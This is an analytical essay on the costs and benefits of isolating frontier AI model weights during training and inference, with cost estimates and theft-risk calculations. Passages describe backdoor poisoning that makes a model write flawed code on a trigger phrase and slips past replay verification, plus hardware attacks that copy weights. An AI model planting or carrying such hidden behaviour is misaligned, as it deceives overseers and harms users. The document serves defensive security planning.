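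In a January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. The memo includes no method for getting a new model onto a classified network. According to Small Wars Journal, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to close the gap between public and national security access to frontier models.

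Claude Gov lagged behind the commercial Claude models in February 2026, but agencies sometimes get a model early. In May, Breaking Defense cited reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos before its public release, but did not say whether the model ran on an isolated network.

The Defense Department took months to switch suppliers. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over military uses of Claude. About six months later, roughly 90% of its classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Negotiation and legal disputes may have taken up some of that time, and the work in Maven, a military data system, had moved months earlier.

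### Lost customers and features

A public product can't run behind an air gap, because customers must be able to reach it. A developer that isolates every copy of a model therefore gives up all sales of that model to the public.

How much a developer loses by withholding a model depends on how many customers leave. If a popular model processes 10 trillion tokens a day, the earlier middle estimate, and the developer earns an average of $2 per million tokens after discounts, its revenue is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Both the token count and the average price are guesses. If the developer offers an older model instead and customers who provide a third of that revenue leave, it loses about $2.4 billion a year, less what it saves on hardware. More customers will leave if a competitor sells something as good as the withheld model.

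Restricted access can preserve some of the revenue while removing features. For example, the Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform, which handles sensitive but unclassified work, isn't air-gapped but offers less than the commercial products. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a paid Claude account at home would take four hours on government systems, and blamed the lack of an API, agents and a connection to email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different features. Still, it suggests that a system that answers questions securely can be far less useful than the same technology connected to a person's other tools.

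### Idle capacity

An isolated group of machines can't lend its spare capacity to customers outside. For a workload of *D* tokens a day, the number of chips an operator needs is

*n* = *D* / (86,400 · *r* · *u*)

where *r* is again the tokens per second one chip can process and *u* is the average share of capacity in use. If shared machines run at 70% and a separate isolated pool at 35%, each token from the isolated pool needs twice the hardware.

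Suppose 1,000 researchers use 100 billion tokens a day, close to the low end of the range that OpenAI's spending figures imply. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, they need about 830 chips on shared machines and 1,650 in the isolated pool. Assuming a chip costs $3 an hour to own and run, the extra chips cost about $22 million a year, and the hardware cost of a million tokens rises from about 60 cents to $1.19.

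A figure of 35% is plausible for a pool that serves one office. If users send requests independently and *m* of them are in progress on average at busy times, the number fluctuates by about √*m*. An operator who keeps room for three times that fluctuation has a busy-time load of

*m* / (*m* + 3√*m*).

The load can be 97% with 10,000 requests in progress, but it is 87% with 400. If the office is busy for ten hours a day and quiet for the rest, the average over 24 hours falls to about 36%. A public service avoids some of this drop because its customers live in many time zones.

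A developer can fill the quiet hours with work that no one is waiting for, such as overnight agents, safety tests or generating training data. It could also use the chips for training, if training and inference run on the same isolated network. So the waste should be smallest where a developer keeps inference next to an isolated training cluster, and largest in a small standalone facility such as the one RAND proposes.

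According to Vox, moving Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer to a secure network cut off a number of scientific projects. Vox describes this as a major reason for planning two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and the other for less secret science. Supercomputers at the laboratory can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now last three to five years. Only part of that expense comes from isolation, because the laboratory replaces its machines regularly and had always planned to move Venado.

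Operators also lose revenue when they shut machines down to investigate a possible break-in. For training clusters, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists lost computing time among the factors that complicate decisions about containing an attack. At $3 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for a day costs $720,000. That is cheap compared with losing a frontier model's weights, but a security team with several false alarms a month would soon be under pressure to ignore new alarms.

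### Secure buildings and vetted staff

Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require "tens of billions in funding". The estimate covers more than inference, and it doesn't separate the price of security from the price of the chips, power and buildings that any large AI data center needs. Nevo would start with small pilot facilities that run finished models and can't train large ones, and build at full scale only after solving the main design problems in the pilots.

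Under this plan the Defense or Energy Department would lead construction. The government would own the facilities, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they do the national laboratories. Taxpayers would then pay much of the cost. Before building, officials would study whether they could convert existing government or commercial sites.

Tens of billions is a large sum even for this industry, but private investment in American AI runs to hundreds of billions, according to Hegseth's memo. A developer that is already building a data center could add some protections, such as thick walls, shielding and separate power rooms, for less than they would cost in a finished building. One that rents its machines would need the landlord's cooperation or a new site.

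Staff costs continue for as long as the site runs. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. Requiring two people at all times doubles that. At $200,000 per person, a two-person post costs about $1.7 million a year. A site may need several such posts, but their total cost is still small compared with the price of the chips.

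Finding staff may be harder than paying them. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and AI companies employ many non-citizens. Nevo wants the government to develop a screening process for AI staff that doesn't slow hiring too much, and thinks this may require changes to employment law. The rules for nuclear power plants are a precedent. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company's classified work relies on cleared engineers who work directly with the government and on cleared safety researchers. Specialists who move to an isolated site have less time for the developer's other products.

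### Slower updates and slower research

Transporting the weights seems to be the quick part of an update. Someone can carry them across the country in a briefcase in a day, and o3 reached Los Alamos within weeks of its release. Testing, accreditation and connecting the model to other systems can take much longer.

Even on an unclassified government platform, ChatGPT took 203 days to go from announcement to launch. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the product on February 9. In June, the company expected to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). The service opened on August 31. It began with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, with other features to follow (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). This was a first installation,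 so later updates may go faster, but it was also an easier case than a classified network.

Late updates delay new features and also raise costs, because developers keep making their serving software more efficient. For example, if updates raised throughput by 3% a month, a site running six-month-old software would need about 19% more chips to do the same work. The operator can avoid this by approving updates faster, but then has less time to check each one for malicious code.

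Slower research is probably the largest cost for a developer that isolates its internal use, and the hardest to measure. If isolation makes 1,000 researchers 10% less productive and each costs the company $1 million a year, the company loses $100 million in wasted salaries, several times the $22 million for idle chips. It also ends the year about five weeks behind where it would have been, which could matter more in a close race than either sum. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra are the closest thing to a test, but a one-week drop in chip use doesn't show how much the research slowed.

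### From the cheapest option to the dearest

The options below are ordered roughly from least to most expensive for a developer with a popular public model. A developer can combine several, and each later option would normally include the monitoring from the first.

| Option | What is lost | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored connected serving | Security staff's time; service to some customers after false alarms | The developer and those customers |
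| Egress caps | Engineering time; freedom to send speech, video and heavy agent traffic from the machines that hold the weights | The developer, and customers who want those features |
| Caps with verification | A protected set of machines for replay; some speed, if the developer makes outputs more repeatable; privacy, because the check needs logs | The developer, and customers who want no record of their requests |
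| Confidential computing | A few percent of throughput when well tuned, but up to 40% in ordinary configurations; the use of chips that don't support it | The developer and its cloud hosts, and customers if prices rise |
| Isolated internal use only | All outside sales of the model; research speed; remote work | Investors, the developer's staff and would-be customers |
| No use outside the training site | All of the above, plus use at other offices, by government sites and by outside evaluators over an API | The same groups, plus agencies and evaluators |

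The order of the middle options is uncertain because it depends on the developer's chips. A developer that uses only recent Nvidia chips might find confidential computing easier than verification, while one that relies on Google's TPUs might find verification easier.

Costs rise most when the developer stops selling the model. At 70% load, the public service in the earlier example needs about 83,000 chips, which cost $2.2 billion a year at $3 an hour. A 3% loss of throughput from confidential computing adds about $67 million. A 30% loss adds about $930 million, so tuning the software is worthwhile. Withdrawing the product costs $7.3 billion in revenue, which would leave the developer more than $5 billion worse off even if it saved the whole $2.2 billion on hardware. It could recover some of that by selling an older model or using the chips for something else.

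That comparison doesn't apply to a model the developer never meant to sell. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, so isolating it would have reduced convenience and slowed research but lost no sales. A developer also loses less by isolating its newest model for a few months before release than it would under a permanent ban.

In the most restrictive option, the weights never leave the training site. Researchers and evaluators would have to travel there, and inference would compete with the next training run for the same chips. The developer could still earn money indirectly if staff took out research results or code that the model had produced, or training data for a weaker model that the developer could sell. But laboratories, agencies and offices elsewhere could not use the model itself.

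The cheapest option can look cheaper than it is, because the developer doesn't pay for all the damage from a theft. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring techniques that work on ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the speeds of a training cluster, where most traffic flows between machines inside the building.

### Whether developers can afford it while competing

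The strongest argument that developers can't afford isolation is that a developer that tried it would lose customers to a rival, because its product would lose features or disappear. The rival would spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers and take the lead. A state that wants the best weights would then steal them from the rival, which has spent less on security, so the first developer would have lost revenue without stopping the state from getting a frontier model.

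Nevo agrees that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't follow. Anthropic gives the same reason for not committing to SL4 unilaterally. Some buyers also reward speed. Hegseth's memo made 30-day delivery a primary criterion for buying models, so a developer whose security reviews take three months could lose business even from a customer with strong reasons to care about espionage.

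The opposing argument is that few people propose isolating everything. Caps, verification and well-tuned confidential computing leave the product on sale and add a few percent of overhead. Isolation would apply only to the most dangerous model, perhaps for a few months, and would mostly affect employees. Developers have already accepted disruption on that scale. Anthropic paused most new product features to work on its defenses, and OpenAI restricted Astra.

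Isolation could also pay for itself by protecting the developer's lead. If it costs $200 million a year and a theft would cost the company $10 billion, it breaks even by cutting the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. But the company's loss depends on who steals the weights. A rival company could use them to take customers, while an intelligence service might use them only for spying or weapons research, which would harm many people without much affecting the developer's sales. Nevo similarly argues that hidden flaws planted by foreign saboteurs for use in a war wouldn't reduce a company's profits in peacetime.

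The argument that these restrictions would put a developer behind its competitors is convincing against isolating a public product, but weak against measures that add a few percent of overhead. For isolated internal use, its strength depends mostly on how much research slows down. A developer with a six-month lead could absorb a five-week delay, but one with a six-week lead would lose most of its advantage.

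To get around the dilemma, Nevo proposes that the government help pay to make strong security available before anyone has to use it. He argues that preparing the tools and facilities doesn't "in and of itself" slow AI progress. That is true, but a developer that later moved its model into such a facility would still work more slowly. An unused facility would also leave a lot of capacity idle. His plan reduces that waste by having the pilot sites run sensitive government work in normal times. In an emergency, they could take in a commercial model if its developer discovers after training that it needs stronger protection.

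## What isolated training protects when inference stays connected

Critics of isolated training say a thief will ignore the guarded cluster and steal the same weights from a connected server. A small calculation shows how much this objection weakens the case for isolated training.

### The risk from two places

Suppose that each year a developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights from the training cluster and a 20% chance of losing them from the inference servers. Both figures are invented, because too few cases have been publicly confirmed to estimate the real rates.

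If the two risks are independent, the developer escapes theft only when both defenses hold. With *a* as the yearly risk from training and *b* as the risk from inference, the chance of at least one theft is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

Isolating the training cluster well enough to cut its risk to 1% lowers the total risk to 20.8%. Isolating inference to the same standard instead lowers it to 10.9%, and doing both lowers it to 2%. Even a perfectly secure training cluster would leave the total at 20%, because it doesn't protect the serving machines.

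Isolating training removes more of the theft risk when inference is already isolated. By itself it removes about a quarter of the total risk, but with inference isolated it removes about four-fifths of what remains. If the risks stayed the same every year, a developer with neither protection would average one year with a theft every 3.6 years. Isolating training would stretch that to 4.8 years, isolating inference to 9.2, and isolating both to 50.

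The critics' argument assumes that inference is riskier than training. If training carried a 20% risk and inference 5%, isolating training alone would cut the total risk from 24% to about 6%. The assumption is plausible for a public service, but nobody has measured it.

### An attacker who can choose

The independent calculation overstates the benefit of isolated training because it assumes each place has its own attacker. An attacker who can compare the two will choose the easier one. Suppose a single attacker can make one attempt a year and knows the odds. It attacks the serving fleet and succeeds 20% of the time. Isolating the training cluster doesn't change that risk, because the attacker would not have targeted the cluster anyway. If the developer isolates inference instead, the attacker switches to the training cluster and the risk falls to 10%. Isolating both lowers it to 1%.

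RAND reached the same view without doing a calculation. It warned that a thief could steal the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive, and that spending more on defenses against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps in defenses against another.

The two places also share weaknesses. One login system may control access to both, the same administrators may look after both, and both may run firmware from the same supplier. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of exploiting such a weakness, that it opens both places, and that isolation doesn't remove it. If *c* is that chance, and *a*′ and *b*′ are the risks that remain specific to each place, then

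*P* = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*′)(1 − *b*′).

To keep the starting risks at 10% and 20%, *a*′ must be about 5.3% and *b*′ about 15.8%. Isolation then lowers these specific risks to 1%.

| What the developer isolates | Independent risks | One attacker, easiest route | Shared weakness of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 20% | 24.2% |
| Training only | 20.8% | 20% | 20.8% |
| Inference only | 10.9% | 10% | 10.9% |
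| Both | 2% | 1% | 6.9% |

With the shared weakness, isolating training removes 3.4 percentage points of risk instead of 7.2, because half of the training risk came from a flaw that also exposes the serving fleet. Isolating both training and serving still leaves a 6.9% risk. A developer that builds two air gaps but manages both through one set of accounts has therefore wasted much of the money it spent on them.

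Properly separating training from serving is expensive. At the highest security level described in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting training methods, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through its own channels. A developer could apply the same rules to training and serving, but it would need two teams of scarce engineers. It might also struggle to find a second chip supplier, because Nvidia has about 92% of the accelerator market (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026).

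Real attackers fall somewhere between the first two columns of results. They don't know the odds exactly, and the easiest route differs between them. An intelligence service that has already recruited a researcher may find the training cluster easier to steal from, while one that knows of an unpublished flaw in a serving program will exploit it. Isolated training stops some attackers of the first kind, even if the second kind is more common. A state with enough people can try both routes at once, which brings the risk closer to the independent case.

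### What the training cluster holds besides the served weights

The calculation so far assumes that both places hold the same file. But a training cluster also holds things that no serving machine needs.

Isolated training can protect the weights of a model that never runs on connected machines. For example, a developer could train a very large model behind the air gap, have it write training data there, and use that data to train a smaller model for sale. A thief who broke into the serving fleet would get only the smaller model. Keeping the large model off the market isn't enough to protect it, since staff may still use it on connected machines, as Anthropic's staff and their agents did heavily with the unreleased Model 2.

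Intermediate checkpoints are less valuable than they may seem. A checkpoint from before safety training will answer dangerous questions, but a thief who has the finished weights can strip out the safety training anyway. Late checkpoints matter mainly because they exist weeks before the final model and are nearly as good. A full series of checkpoints would also help a rival study how the training worked.

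Training code may be worth more to a rival than any single model, because it helps the rival build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving each year. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of unpublished methods could do a $900 million training run for roughly $300 million. An air gap keeps the code files in, but people can still carry the ideas out in their heads. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspects that protecting most such secrets would cost too much (Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*). The weights also reveal some of the methods used to train them, so running them on connected servers undoes part of this protection.

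Training data is easier than weights to keep inside the isolated environment. At two bytes per token, a collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up 30 terabytes, ten times the size of the weights assumed earlier. It also doesn't need to be on the machines that serve the model.

### Tampering with the training run

The most distinctive benefit of isolated training is protection against attackers who want to change the model. IAPS lists sabotage, along with theft, as a reason a rival state might attack an AI data center, particularly if armed forces or vital industries come to depend on the models.

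An attacker who gets into a training cluster could add examples that teach the model to write flawed code when a prompt contains a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Every copy made from that run would have the hidden behavior, including the trusted copy that a developer uses for inference verification. Replaying a customer's prompt on the trusted copy would therefore produce the same answer the customer received, and the check would not detect the tampering. But an intruder who alters the weights on one serving machine changes only that machine's answers, which a replay could expose.

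An air gap around training makes it harder to corrupt a model, because an attacker can't log in from abroad and edit the training data or the code that scores the model's work. Once a model has been corrupted in training, the developer can't repair it by securing the servers that run it, however well it does so.

An air gap is a weaker defense against sabotage than against theft. A saboteur doesn't need to get anything out, so limiting outgoing data doesn't help. Training also needs outside data, so an attacker can publish poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to collect them and carry them across the gap. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about coordinated attacks that corrupt both the software and the training data. If the developer then offers the poisoned model to the public, the attacker can trigger its hidden behavior from an ordinary account.

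### How much of a model's life the air gap covers

The weights become worth stealing once a late checkpoint is better than any model the thief could get for free, and they lose most of that value once somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

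The gap is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking, as of October. The UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). One comparison in *How far behind are open models* gives a gap of around ten months.

Let *e* be the number of months before the end of training when checkpoints are already worth stealing. Let *d* be the time from the end of training to the first use on a connected machine, *w* the time from the end of training to public release, and *L* the time from release until a free equivalent appears. Isolated training then covers this share of the valuable period:

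(*e* + *d*) / (*e* + *w* + *L*).

If *e* is one month, *w* is three months and *L* is four months, the weights are valuable for eight months. For a thief who mainly wants a hacking tool, *L* might be seven months, which would bring the total to eleven.

| First use on a connected machine | Months covered | Share of 8 months | Share of 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At public release | 4 | 50% | 36% |
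| One month after training ends | 2 | 25% | 18% |
| One day after training ends | About 1 | 13% | 9% |

Current practice looks closest to the bottom row. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for only 24 hours. If that version was made before training ended, the covered share was even smaller.

A model's isolation may end long before its public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Mythos Preview on April 7 as the company's most capable model. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that Anthropic didn't offer the model to the public but gave a selected group of technology companies access. Outside testing can also end isolation early, because testers usually reach a model over a network. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release,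 according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

Isolating training only delays a patient thief. A state that steals the weights on the first day of connected use still has them for the remaining months, which is seven of the eight months in the bottom row and four in the top row. Even a short delay can matter when models improve quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, 2026, and *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Mythos Preview was far ahead of it two months later. A thief who had to wait those two months to steal Opus 4.6 would have had Anthropic's second-best model.

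If the developer also moves internal use and testing behind the air gap, it can get from the bottom row to the top one without postponing the release. This adds three months of protection, far more than isolating the training cluster alone provides. Researchers would work more slowly during those three months.

### Whether inference is the easier half to secure

The critics' argument assumes that inference will remain less secure than training. Some researchers think inference could be easier to protect, because its software can stay fixed and its users need very little access.

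A serving machine repeats the same few operations and sends out text. Rinberg and colleagues count this predictability as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the size of the weights. The developer can approve one version of the software, block everything else and replay a sample of the answers.

Training is much less predictable than inference because researchers change the code constantly. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* gives an informed guess that 90% of researchers at frontier developers who fine-tune models do so with scripts on machines that can read the weights. Such a researcher could save a copy and carry it away in pieces. Files the size of those pieces are common in AI research, so they wouldn't necessarily stand out. Training an agent also involves a lot of inference, as the model practices tasks with software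 tools. If any of those tools need the internet, the training cluster isn't isolated.

Brundage argues that almost no use of a model, even by researchers, requires direct access to the weights. He compares weights to the private keys that secure websites. Billions of people rely on those keys every day, yet the keys stay inside closely guarded equipment. The comparison shows that wide use and tight security are compatible, but a key is tiny and is used for one simple calculation in a small device, while a frontier model needs dozens of accelerators.

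Developers could also limit access during training. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, keeps the weights on its own server and gives researchers a few basic commands. A researcher sends in examples and a formula for scoring the model's answers. The server works out how the weights should change, applies the update when told to, and returns sample answers. The changes go into a LoRA, a small set of added weights, so the main weights don't change. Redwood Research thinks that most research at frontier developers could work this way, apart from studies of a model's inner workings. If so, the large number of people with deep access is partly due to habit, and developers could reduce it. The server would still need protection, and a researcher might use the commands to train harmful behavior into the model unnoticed.

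The case for inference is weaker for today's public services. They run hundreds or thousands of copies of the model, many on other companies' machines, and every copy processes text from strangers. Customers expect to send enormous numbers of requests, which Rinberg and colleagues consider the attacker's main advantage. Because the service has to answer those requests, its outgoing traffic can't be cut to almost nothing, as a training cluster's can.

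Outside hosts also expose the hardware to attack. Jain and colleagues describe two demonstrated attacks. In Hermes, an eavesdropper with physical access to the link between a server's main processor and its accelerator reconstructed a neural network exactly. TunnelS used modified drivers on a machine outside the serving system to copy data from an accelerator's memory. It relied on idle capacity on the same kind of link and didn't interrupt the service.

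Served weights stay the same for months, so an attacker can collect them a little at a time. During training, the weights change at every step, so pieces taken from the accelerators on different days don't belong to the same version. An attacker who can reach a saved checkpoint avoids this problem, because the checkpoint doesn't change.

Fixed weights also make some defenses simpler. The CloakLM software scatters the weights around an accelerator's memory, so someone who copies the raw memory gets them scrambled. The model still runs at nearly full speed. But CloakLM doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the hypervisor or firmware, as a hostile cloud company might. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. They consider inference a high-risk phase, but also the one that software can most easily protect.

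A developer could make its serving fleet more like the one Brundage has in mind by using fewer sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights, during both training and use, in the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others. The proposal is meant to help countries monitor each other's AI use, but it would also remove most of the outside hosts. Answers would be slower, and the developer would lose some customers.

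More of the necessary technology also has to mature. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security needed most. Deploying confidential computing came fourth in importance, and building a tamperproof module for weights came eighth. So inference is probably easier to secure in purpose-built facilities at a few sites, with a narrow interface, than in the public fleets that developers run now.

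### When isolated training is worth having

Isolated training is worthwhile on its own if the cluster holds something valuable that will stay off connected machines for months, which could be a large model that only produces training data or a new model whose internal users also work behind the air gap. It is also worthwhile if the developer mainly fears sabotage or losing its training code, or if an assessment finds that the training cluster is easier to steal from than the serving fleet. The last condition might apply to a developer that serves its model from one well-guarded site while hundreds of researchers have direct access to the weights.

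If a developer will run the same weights on connected servers within weeks and worries mostly about theft by a state, isolating training makes sense only if the developer also protects inference. Against a single attacker who picks the easiest route, isolating training removes no risk while inference is poorly protected. Once inference is isolated, isolating training cuts the annual risk of theft from 10% to 1%. If a theft would cost $10 billion, as in the earlier example, this reduces the expected loss by $900 million a year.

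The developer should therefore spend first on whichever side is weaker. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to arrange. A developer that expects to need both kinds of protection by 2029 may have to start on the training site before its serving fleet is secure, even though the site will do little to prevent theft at first.

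Isolated training isn't worth its cost to a developer that plans to publish the weights soon after training, or whose agents use each new model on connected machines from the first day. It also isn't worth it if the same administrators and logins will control both training and inference, or if the money would come out of the budget for protecting the inference servers. Such a developer still has to guard against tampering, but it can start with cheaper measures, such as requiring two people to approve changes to the training code and keeping a signed record of the data used in each run.
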